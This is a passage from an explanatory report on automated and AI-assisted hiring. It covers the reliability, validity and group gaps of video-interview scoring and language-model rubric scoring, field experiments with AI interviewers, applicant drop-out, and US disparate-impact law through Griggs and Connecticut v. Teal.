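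With a reliability of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 5.3 points. An applicant whose true score is three points above the cut-off would fail about 28% of the time, similar to the 25% in the earlier aptitude test example. Software removes the differences between interviewers, but an applicant can still remember a better example on one day than on another.

Personality scores seem less stable. *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, advises employers to be cautious because the evidence was mixed. It gave some support to models trained on observers' descriptions of personality, but not to those trained on people's descriptions of themselves. Liff and colleagues report that the average retest correlation in that research was 0.50 after about two weeks.

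The competency scores also overlap. Communication scores correlated 0.74 on average with scores for other competencies, but less strongly with human ratings of communication. Someone who expresses herself clearly may therefore also receive high marks for teamwork, composure and problem solving. Human interviewers have the same trouble rating qualities separately.

Five employers supplied performance data for 1,124 people. The correlation between interview scores and performance averaged 0.24, ranging from 0.20 to 0.27. The comparable uncorrected figure for structured interviews with human raters is 0.32. If the performance measures have a reliability of 0.60, correcting for their measurement error raises the 0.24 to about 0.31, the same as the average validity of aptitude tests.

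The performance measures varied widely. One employer used customer satisfaction surveys, and another had supervisors rate maintenance workers on a single three-point question. Nobody rated the same interviews by hand, so it isn't clear whether the software or the choice of jobs explains the difference between 0.24 and 0.32.

### Reducing group gaps in the model

Developers can reduce group gaps while fitting the model. Vendors commonly claim to remove inputs that contribute to gaps. Liff and colleagues used the method of Rottman et al., which makes the software minimise a sum of penalties:

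total penalty = prediction error + λ × size of the weights + β × gaps between groups

The λ term stops the model from relying too heavily on chance patterns in the training data. A higher β narrows the gaps but usually lowers agreement with the human ratings. Two psychologists chose a value of β that made the gaps small with little loss of agreement. This choice is a value judgement, like choosing a point on a Pareto curve.

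The resulting standardized gaps ranged from −0.14 to 0.06, where a negative figure means a lower average for women, older applicants or a racial minority. But those figures come from the interviews used to build the models. At the four employers where the researchers could check, the range was −0.20 to 0.10. A gap of 0.20 gives an impact ratio of 0.84 if half of the higher-scoring group passes, and 0.69 if only 10% pass.

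HireVue had no demographic records for the interviews used in training, so software estimated each applicant's sex, race and age from a video image. Its reported accuracy for race was 87%. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If the software randomly misclassified 13% of each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 0.19 would appear as 0.14.

Even with that adjustment, the gaps are far smaller than the 0.79 gap on aptitude tests, and the validity is similar. An employer with thousands of applicants would have good reason to try an automated interview in place of its test, although the evidence on automated interviews comes from five employers and one vendor and is much more limited than the evidence on tests.

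Using one model widely can also harm applicants in a way that an individual employer won't notice. Suppose each of five employers has a 25% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, she has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all five. If they all use a model that gives her a lower score because of her dialect, the same error can lead all five to reject her.

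### Language models that score against a rubric

A language model with a rubric needs no performance records or past ratings from the employer, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes for rejected applicants and doesn't learn the habits of a particular set of interviewers. Its scores still reflect what it learned about good answers from its developers' training data, most of which the employer can't inspect. Hickman, Liff and colleagues noted in 2024 that employers can adjust their own trained models for fairness, but the researchers knew of no method for reducing bias in language models' outputs.

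One of the best results comes from *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which tested a system for interviews in which candidates move through a series of short exercises. One language model prepares the transcript, and others each score a single criterion. With a leading model, the system was as reliable as human experts and did better than smaller models trained for the task. The system used only text, while the experts had watched the videos, so some of the disagreement between them may have come from information missing from the text.

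A simple prompt can produce much less useful scores. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate ten answers to common interview questions, with 4,600 ratings in total:

| Rating | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|
| No hire | 0% |
| Leaning no hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong hire | 0.4% |

An employer using these scores could pass about 9% or 86% of answers, but no share in between unless it broke ties some other way. But all ten answers came from a popular collection of model answers, so they may have been of similar quality, and real applicants' answers would probably vary more. The study also reports that question type changed the rating of an identical answer by two grades, but each question had its own answer, so the difference could equally come from the answers.

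When each model repeated the same rating, reliability ranged from 0.16 for the least consistent model to 0.85 for the most consistent. These figures would look better if the answers being rated had differed more. An employer can easily reduce random error, unlike a consistent mistake, by running the model several times and averaging the scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 20 runs would raise a reliability of 0.16 to 0.79.

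Changing the model can matter as much as changing the interviewer. Two versions of GPT-5.4 produced rankings of the ten answers that correlated at only 0.25, while rankings from some models made by different companies correlated at 0.87. One version always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "leaning no hire", and another always rated them "leaning hire". An employer that switches models partway through a hiring round may therefore apply two different cut-offs.

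Wording and culture can affect scores as well. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on interview transcripts from India and the UK. According to the summary in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), the two countries' scores still differed after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region. They attribute the difference to language, although some of it could also reflect what the applicants said. Hiding applicants' names would not remove such a gap.

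### Missing evidence and the option to defer

An incomplete answer can also get the same rubric score as a bad one. An applicant who never mentions checking her work may check it every day. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested a procedure that treats the two cases differently. It rejects an applicant only if a quotation from her answer supports a negative judgement on at least one of three criteria, and advances her only if quotations support positive judgements on all three. Otherwise, it defers the decision.

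A further check compares three wordings of the same answer, one standard, one conversational and one concise. If the decisions differ, the procedure defers all three. Alsayed compared it with simpler methods on 216 invented answers:

| Method | Decisions made | Deferred | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 154 | 62 | 3 |
| Positive, negative or missing evidence | 200 | 16 | 9 |
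| Evidence, quotations and consistent wording | 184 | 32 | 7 |

The wording check deferred 11 decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgements, so this extra safeguard mostly held back decisions that seemed right. The numerical method disagreed with the reference least often, but only because it left more cases undecided. AI also helped produce the reference judgements, so the figures measure agreement with them, not how well anyone would do a job.

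Deferring is still useful if someone then asks the applicant for the missing information, but not if the employer treats a deferred applicant as rejected. Short answers are a common cause of missing evidence. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of a chatbot interviewer, found that low word counts and a lack of detail can limit scoring accuracy. It also found some evidence that language-model scores improved predictions of work outcomes beyond a personality questionnaire, but there is much less evidence of this kind for rubric scoring than for trained models.

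### Applicants who use AI

Applicants can use the same technology. They can photograph a question on an unsupervised test and copy the answer from a chatbot, or read out a generated script in an asynchronous interview. Campion warns that language models may leave unsupervised remote tests open to cheating and cast doubt on all written information from candidates, and says there are so far more questions than research answers.

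A few applicants who use AI can do considerable damage to selection if places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them qualified, take a test with a validity of 0.31 to compete for 200 places. Suppose also that everyone who uses AI gets a top score, and that AI users are as likely to be qualified as anyone else.

| Applicants using AI | Qualified share of those accepted | Other applicants' chance of passing |
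|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 20% |
| 50 | 64% | 16% |
| 100 | 60% | 11% |
| 200 | 50% | 0% |

If one applicant in ten uses AI, the test loses about 40% of its advantage over random selection. If one in five does, the test in effect selects at random from the applicants who used AI. An employer that sees more high scores may raise the cut-off, which mainly removes honest applicants.

The ten interview answers rated in *Scale Collapse* were freely available online, and 86% of their ratings were "leaning hire" or better. As a rough estimate, an applicant with no relevant experience who recited one of them would usually have passed a cut-off at that level.

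Alsayed's procedure of checking quotations cannot solve this problem. A language model wrote all the answers in that experiment, so they described no real events. Checking the quotations could confirm only that an answer contained certain words, not that the applicant had done what it described.

Employers are worse off when applicants use AI on both screens than on one, because the same people do well on the test and in the recorded interview, and the two results seem to confirm each other. A live, supervised interview removes the advantage of those who used AI on the test, but about half of them would still pass an interview cut-off set at the average. Retesting finalists under supervision would catch more of them, but it can't bring back the honest applicants who were displaced at the first screen.

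### What vendors have disclosed

In 2020 Manish Raghavan and colleagues published a review of the public claims of 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring assessments. Barach describes the fairness evidence they found as limited and hard to compare. The review is now mainly a historical record, because it predates most of the studies described here and came out before employers could use language models with a rubric.

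Vendors and large employers have since published more. Campion counts nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection published in leading journals since 2016, including the work by Liff and colleagues. Amazon has released *Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation*, a study of software that scores spoken answers in a job simulation.

HireVue's marketing describes psychometric assessments and structured interviews as the most scientifically valid selection methods, citing Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates. Sackett and colleagues have since lowered the estimates for both methods. Research on these methods in general also can't establish that a particular automated version works.

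Outsiders still can't fully check the published results. Liff and colleagues offer anonymised inputs and performance data on request, but HireVue keeps the full list of questions, the recordings and the transcripts private. Liff and colleagues report gaps by sex, race and age, but not for disabled applicants or non-native speakers, the groups for whom speech recognition and time limits are most likely to cause errors.

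## Field evidence on tests and automated interviews in real hiring

Field studies of real hiring show whether recruiters ignore scores and whether applicants refuse the test or interview that produces them. Validation studies, which compare scores with later performance, leave out both.

Economists studied ordinary tests in real hiring before they studied AI interviews. David Autor and David Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, found no evidence that standardized assessments harmed minority applicants at retail stores. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that when managers overrode a test-based score, the people they hired stayed for less time than those the score would have selected. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, cite both papers as forerunners of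 their own experiments on AI interviews.

A test with a large score gap between groups won't necessarily reduce minority hiring if the informal judgement it joins or replaces already favoured the higher-scoring group just as strongly. The finding on managers supports combining scores by a fixed formula, but length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager could reasonably prefer a better worker who leaves sooner.

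### An AI interviewer and a human judge

The largest experiment with automated interviews separates two tasks that recruiters normally do together, conducting the interview and judging it. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. According to the August 2025 version of the paper, the company received 70,884 applications in three months and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. About 60% got an interview with an AI voice agent, 20% with a human recruiter, and 20% could choose between the two.

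Each applicant had a 10- to 20-minute interview, and those who completed it took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A recruiter judged every applicant on the interview and test together, without scores from the AI, and used a recording and transcript if the AI had conducted the interview.

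| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The 12% relative rise in offers amounts to about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, with a margin of error of about six. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who answered a survey had predicted a higher offer rate, and 61% had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

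More of the AI's interviewees were still employed after a month because more of them received offers and started work. Among those who started, retention did not differ. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives a 6% advantage in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started the job, but that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

Equal retention suggests that the extra hires were not much worse than the rest, as they might have been if recruiters had just lowered their standards. It doesn't prove this, because if only 70% of the extra starters had stayed, the overall retention rate would have fallen by less than two points, which is within the margin of error of about three. The 2026 version also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

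Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. In the 2026 version, they argue that the AI reduces differences between interviewers while still adapting to each applicant. If so, it removes some of the random error that arises when one recruiter asks about an applicant's experience and another forgets to.

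The extra hires could have other explanations. Recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did, for example because the applicant lived too far away. The AI also interviewed applicants much sooner after they applied. Because people who want these jobs often apply to several recruiting companies at once, some of the extra hires may have come from reaching good applicants before a competitor did. The random assignment changed the interviewer, the speed and the number of early endings together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

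Recruiters also knew whether the AI or a recruiter had conducted each interview. On a three-point scale, they gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90, because they gave the AI's interviews fewer of the lowest scores. But applicants interviewed by the AI did slightly worse on the language test, averaging 3.15 out of 6, compared with 3.24 for those interviewed by recruiters. Recruiters may have been harder on applicants they had met, or more weak applicants may have reached the test after AI interviews.

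### How the interviewer changed the weight of the test

This experiment also provides rare evidence on how recruiters combine an interview with a test. Jabarian and Henkel measured this among applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, because recruiters did not have to record interview scores for the others. The next table, from the 2025 version, shows how much higher the chance of an offer was when a score was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the other two scores, the recruiter, the job and some applicant characteristics.

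| Score | After a human interview | After an AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Language test | 11.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Analytical test | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

Recruiters relied less on the interview score when the AI had conducted the interview. They also relied more on the language test, though this change could be due to chance. The shift away from interview scores was strongest among recruiters who had said that interviews mattered more to them than tests, which fits the idea that they trusted their own interviews more than the AI's.

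An employer that automates its interviews may therefore give its test more weight without deciding to. If the test has the larger score gap between groups, offers could become less equal even though the scoring of both screens stayed the same. A fixed formula for combining the scores would prevent this.

In a survey of applicants, about 3% of those who had spoken to the AI felt the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% of those who had spoken to a person. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and applicants' feeling that they were treated fairly does not show that pass rates were equal.

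Jabarian and Henkel set out the plan for their study, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), on 7 March 2025, the day the first applications came in. Two University of Chicago centres, Google Cloud's research programme and the Swiss National Foundation funded the work. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. In August 2025, after the experiment had ended, Jabarian became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid post.

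Zhao and Wei point out that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. One month is also short for an industry where, by American estimates, up to 60% of call-centre workers leave each year. Jabarian himself told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Drop-out as a hidden screen

Abandoning an application rules an applicant out just as failing a test does. Employers seldom count dropouts as part of selection, but they can outnumber the applicants a test removes.

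In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how many applicants an interview deters. In 2024 they advertised three real jobs in the US, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They told all applicants they had passed a first stage, then randomly varied the next stage.

| Next step | Applicants | Continued |
|---|---|---|
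| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview by video call | 94 | 68% |
| Asynchronous interview | 2,535 | 40% |

The asynchronous interview lowered continuation by 45 percentage points and the live one by 17, although both used the same five questions. Only 94 people were invited to a live interview, so the 68% continuation rate for that format has a margin of error of about nine points. The 28-point difference between the formats is still far too large to be due to chance.

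Applicants seem to have disliked recording themselves on video more than being scored by software. Completion was six percentage points lower for video than for audio. It was three points lower when applicants were told that AI would assess their answers, but that difference could be due to chance.

To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed job advertisements and interview invitations to 606 people with matching skills. Those who imagined an asynchronous interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). Both beliefs were associated with a lower stated chance of completing the interview. Discomfort with new technology did not clearly matter. Because the invitations were hypothetical, the evidence on motives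 is weaker than the evidence on drop-out itself.

In this experiment, drop-out was almost unrelated to CV scores, so strong applicants left too. Among the quarter of applicants with the best CV scores, 89% continued when they only had to click a link and 40% when they had to record an interview. That is a fall of 48 points, compared with 45 points for all applicants. Aka and colleagues describe the effect as concentrated among the most qualified applicants, which overstates the difference.

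Drop-out lowers the expected performance of hires even when those who leave are as good as those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 posts and the interview has a validity of 0.42. If 850 people took the interview, the 20 highest scorers would perform 0.99 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.87 if 400 took it. But an employer that could hold live interviews with only 100 randomly chosen applicants, of whom 68 turned up, would get an average of 0.49. A recorded interview taken by 400 people would produce an average of 0.64 even if its validity were only 0.31. Asynchronous interviews can therefore give the employer better hires despite the drop-out, but applicants bear much of the burden.

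Men completed the asynchronous interview about 5 percentage points more often than women, but there was no such gap when people only had to click a link. The overall completion rate of 40% implies that roughly 42% of men and 37% of women completed the interview, an impact ratio of about 0.88 before any answers were scored. Avery and colleagues found no similar difference by race.

### Longer interviews and a choice of interviewer

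Drop-out was higher still in the experiments by Aka and colleagues, whose paper was titled *Better Together* in an earlier version. The experiments used a conversational AI interview from the recruitment platform micro1 that takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task. In one experiment, 25,536 applicants for a junior software job were invited to the interview, and 25% completed it. Recruiters could still choose from the other 19,133, but in practice they considered only people who had finished.

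Education, experience, sex and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to leave than men, and each extra year of experience raised the chance of leaving by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Everyone in this group received the same invitation, so it is unclear how many would have left anyway. In the comparison by Avery and colleagues, 15% of applicants did not click a link, which suggests that some would have.

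People who finished the interview may have wanted a job more. Five months later, Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants, most of whom had high résumé scores. Of those who had dropped out, 16% listed a new job, compared with 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it. Those who failed gained nothing from this employer, so the difference probably reflects how actively each group was looking for work. An applicant with a job and two children has less time for a 40-minute interview than one who is unemployed, whatever their ability.

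The roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview spent about 4,170 hours on it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the better shortlist saved recruiters about 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

Refusals were much rarer in the Philippines. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to speak to one, and another 7% because the system failed. These applicants were taking a short phone call, which may take less effort than starting a recording alone. When they could choose, 78% chose the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a main reason, because the AI was available at any time.

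Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on both tests, averaging 3.1 out of 6 on language compared with 3.4 for those who chose a person. A recruiter who noticed this could start to treat the choice as a sign of ability, which would make it another screen even if the employer had offered it as a courtesy. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled the consequences. In the model, if the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because people pick the interviewer that makes them look better. If the employer uses the choice, able applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than under random assignment.

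### Recruiters and software judging the same answers

Avery and colleagues had both recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the 1,019 asynchronous interviews in their main sample. The tool, a trained model that reads only the transcript, belonged to the interview platform, which more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time. Four professional evaluators watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring guide, and at least one of them scored each applicant.

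The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on average. The evaluators scored men 0.11 higher, a difference that could be chance. The AI also gave higher scores to applicants from minorities that are underrepresented in technology jobs, mainly Black and Hispanic people, while the evaluators gave them lower scores than white and Asian applicants. These gaps led to different shortlists:

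| | All who completed the interview | Evaluators' top 25% | AI's top 25% | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The table has no separate top 10% column for the evaluators because so many of their scores were tied that the cut-offs for the top 10% and top 25% coincided. An employer that wanted only the top 10% would have needed another way to choose among the tied applicants.

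A shortlist with more women can be less fair by some definitions. From these shares, women's chance of reaching the evaluators' top 25% was about 0.84 times men's, while men's chance of reaching the AI's top 25% was about 0.65 times women's. An auditor using the 0.80 threshold would question the AI's list but not the evaluators'. Part of the AI's gap probably reflects differences in the jobs men and women applied for and in their backgrounds. Women scored 0.19 points higher than men on the AI's five-point scale, but only about 0.10 points higher after adjustment for characteristics such as education and experience.

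Counting drop-out changes the result again. Multiplying women's ratios of 0.88 for completion and 0.84 for the evaluators' shortlist gives about 0.74, so the two steps together fail the 0.80 check that each passes alone. With the AI's shortlist, women's higher scores outweigh their higher drop-out, and men's overall ratio is about 0.74. These figures are approximate, but they show how much the result of auditing only the scoring can differ from the result for all applicants.

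Whether the AI overrated women or the evaluators underrated them depends on how the applicants would have performed. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted later employment about equally well for men and women. In Cleary's test for bias, this suggests that the prediction lines for men and women have similar slopes, but one line could still be higher than the other, in which case the scores would underpredict or overpredict women's success.

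### What the AI's scores predicted

About a year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. About 44% of the applicants had found a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having done so, compared with 3.9 points for the evaluators' scores. When both scores were in the same equation, the association for the AI score was nearly as large as before, while the one for the evaluators' scores fell to 0.9 points.

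Neither score predicted much, with results equivalent to correlations of about 0.14 for the AI and 0.08 for the evaluators. The difference between them was also uncertain, since one that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The AI's advantage in predicting which previously unemployed people found work was similarly uncertain.

The clearest advantage was in predicting who held a senior position, but Avery and colleagues had not registered that measure in advance. The result may also reflect the seniority applicants already had more than their later progress. A person who was already a senior programmer when she applied could give more impressive examples in the interview and still have a senior title a year later.

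Random error in the evaluators' scores explains little of the difference. Their scores for the same 100 applicants correlated 0.66. If 0.66 is the reliability of one evaluator's scores, averaging the scores of all four would raise the correlation with finding a new job only from 0.08 to about 0.09.

A halo effect may explain more. The evaluators' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, while the AI's correlated at about 0.5. Adding later answers improved the AI's predictions but hardly changed the evaluators'. The evaluators may have decided after the first answer. An employer could reduce this problem by having different people score different questions. The evaluators' scores also drifted during the day and predicted less well towards the end. There were only four evaluators, so recruiters elsewhere may not make the same mistakes to the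 same extent.

Getting a new job is also different from performing well in one. It can depend on how hard someone searches, how many contacts they have and whether they wanted to move at all. An applicant who stayed happily in her old job would count as a failure. The outcome could also depend on the screen itself, because other employers use the same platform. If some of them hired based on similar AI scores, those scores would predict who got hired even if they didn't predict job performance.

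The Australian Research Council funded the study. Avery and colleagues thank HireVue's Josh Liff among those who gave feedback.

### Adding an AI report to the résumé

Aka and colleagues tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters who would otherwise have only a résumé and a software score for how well it matches the job. In their first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the AI interview. The experiment randomized whether an applicant's recruiter saw the AI's report, which rates each skill on a four-point scale. Hiring managers did not know whether the recruiter had seen it.

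In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with an invitation to the AI interview.

| | Shortlisted applicants | Passed final interview, résumé only | Passed final interview, with AI report | Margin of error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who had completed the AI interview | 140 | 29% | 46% | 17 points |
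| Whole hiring process | 70 | 34% | 54% | 23 points |

These experiments had thousands of applicants but measured the outcome only for people on the shortlists, so they are less precise than they look. In the second experiment, recruiters in each group shortlisted 35 people, of whom 12 passed after ordinary screening and 19 after the AI interview. That difference of seven people could be due to chance. Recruiters using the AI also chose from a larger group of applicants, which by one of the researchers' calculations could account for 4.5 points of the 20-percentage-point difference in pass rates.

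The first experiment is stronger evidence that the report itself helps, because everyone in it had already completed the interview. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with lower résumé scores but stronger skill ratings. The résumé score could not distinguish among the best applicants because many of them scored close to the maximum.

The AI interview may help partly by exposing exaggeration. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview listed a required skill on their résumé but received the AI's lowest rating for it, "Not Familiar". An independent software developer read 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of 180 judgements about whether an applicant had shown a skill, and was stricter than the AI on the other seven. This supports the AI's reading of the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether nervous applicants knew more than they managed to say.

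Historical records from the platform suggest that the reports add most for junior jobs. Aka and colleagues measured how often a prediction would rank a random applicant who passed the final interview above a random one who failed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding the AI's ratings to ordinary information raised the figure from 62% to 79% for junior applicants and from 78% to 86% for others. All these applicants had already passed a recruiter's screening, so the figures may differ for a full applicant pool.

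The final interview is a limited measure of success. Candidates may do well in both the AI interview and the human one because they have technical skill, or because they explain themselves fluently. Aka and colleagues did not observe how well anyone worked or how long they stayed. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which keeps its prompts and scoring procedures secret.

### Equal totals and unequal parts in Barcelona

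Experiments like these last a few months and compare a few versions of a process. *Applied and Filtered* covers five years of records, up to September 2022, from the public employment agency Barcelona Activa. Each of the roughly 497,000 records pairs one candidate with one vacancy. An agency analyst turned the employer's requirements into search terms for TalentClue, a commercial platform, and chose a shortlist from the matching profiles it returned. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters they used.

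Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal when the auditors separated them by type of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
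| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

A total can hide such differences because it counts a part-time cleaning job and a full-time engineering job equally. Women's overall share of hires can stay close to men's even when women do well in low-paid work and badly in better-paid work. Within 15 of 20 sectors, the system also matched women to vacancies with lower average salaries than it did men.

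The gap between women and men also varied with age. Women aged 46 to 55 reached the shortlist about 0.77 times as often as men of the same age, compared with 0.94 times for women in the youngest group. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but are missing from the data. They may never have registered, the process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

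The audit data cannot show what caused any of these gaps. They include no information on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records omit the candidate's gender. Women and men may have differed in ways that mattered for the jobs, or the employers, analysts or platform may have treated them differently. The same person can also appear in many records, but the statistical tests treat each record as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. The equal totals are also uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

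The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no known change to the software. Both rates roughly halved over the same period, so greater competition for each vacancy may explain part of the change. Audits in 2017 and 2022 would have produced different results for the same system. The European Union funded the research, and its author works for Eticas, an auditing firm that could benefit from the continuous monitoring the paper recommends.

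### Which outcome counts as success

The studies can seem to agree that AI improves hiring, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Applicants lost before assessment | Who did better | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer | 5% of AI interviews ended in refusal, 7% in technical failure | Applicants who spoke to the AI | Offer, job start, one month's employment |
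| Avery and colleagues | Interview formats; AI or human scoring | 60% of those invited to record answers | Women with AI scoring, men with human scoring | New job within a year, with any employer |
| Aka and colleagues | Résumé alone or with AI interview report | 75% of those invited | Applicants with weaker résumés but stronger skill ratings | Passing a final interview |
| *Applied and Filtered* | Groups in past records | Unknown | Men in full-time and better-paid jobs | Reaching a shortlist |

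Only Jabarian and Henkel followed people into the jobs they had applied for. Their experiment tested an automated interviewer but left all the judgements to recruiters, so it offers no support for letting software reject applicants. Avery and colleagues did test automated scoring, but they compared the scores with a general indicator of success in the labour market, not with how people did in the job they had applied for.

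Two of the studies used LinkedIn, and their results do not match well. Avery and colleagues found that higher AI scores were associated with more new jobs. In the sample that Aka and colleagues traced, 23% of those who had passed the AI interview listed a new job after five months, compared with 21% of those who had failed. Those who passed included the shortlisted applicants, some of whom may have got the job they had applied for. The AI systems, jobs and periods all differed, so neither result refutes the other. But if passing a technical interview hardly predicts who finds work, finding work may be a poor way to judge whether the interview measured technical skill.

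Drop-out also affects these comparisons. In the study by Avery and colleagues, the AI and the evaluators judged only the 40% of invited applicants who had recorded answers, and Aka and colleagues compared reports only for the quarter who had finished. A scoring system could rank those people perfectly and still leave the employer with a worse choice of applicants than a simpler screen that more people would complete. To compare whole processes, an employer would have to randomly assign applicants to them before sending any invitations, count everyone who dropped out, and follow the people it hired long enough to see how well they worked.

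## How the law judges each screen and the whole process

In the United States, an employer may have to justify a screen that rejects a disproportionate share of a protected group, even if its final hires are balanced. But the employer may keep the screen if it can show that the screen helps choose people for the job.

The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact, the lawyers' term for adverse impact, requires no proof of intent.

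A disparate-impact case has up to three steps, according to the *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) from the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group. The worker first shows that a policy or practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then justify the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, for instance with evidence that people who do well on it also do well at work. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

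Congress wrote these steps into Title VII in 1991. The worker normally has to show the effect of each practice she challenges, but if she shows that the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The parts are easy to separate when an employer sets separate cut-offs for its test and its interview, but may not be when a recruiter forms one overall impression from test results, notes and references.

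### Griggs and the aptitude tests at Duke Power

At its power station in Draper, North Carolina, Duke Power employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the labour department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests, one of general ability and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

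In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Duke Power's job requirements, which included two aptitude tests, were unlawful. The company had no evidence that the requirements predicted job performance, and white employees hired before it introduced them were doing satisfactory work. The Court cited another case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two, an impact ratio of about 0.10. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse the tests.

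Griggs left employers free to use aptitude tests that they could connect to the job. Validity estimates have fallen since then, which weakens this connection somewhat, though an average validity of 0.31 is still well above zero. The lower estimates may matter more at the third step, where a rejected applicant could propose a structured interview as the alternative. On the averages from Sackett and colleagues, a structured interview predicts performance better than an aptitude test and has less than a third of the Black–white gap. An employer with 10,000 applicants would reply that it can't interview them all. Cheap automated interviews weaken that reply if the employer's own evidence shows that they work.

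### Teal and the balanced final result

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the case most directly about separate screens. Four Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency were provisional supervisors. To keep the posts permanently, they first had to pass a written test, which they failed. The state then chose among those who had passed, considering past work, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and applying what the lower court called an affirmative-action programme.

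| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
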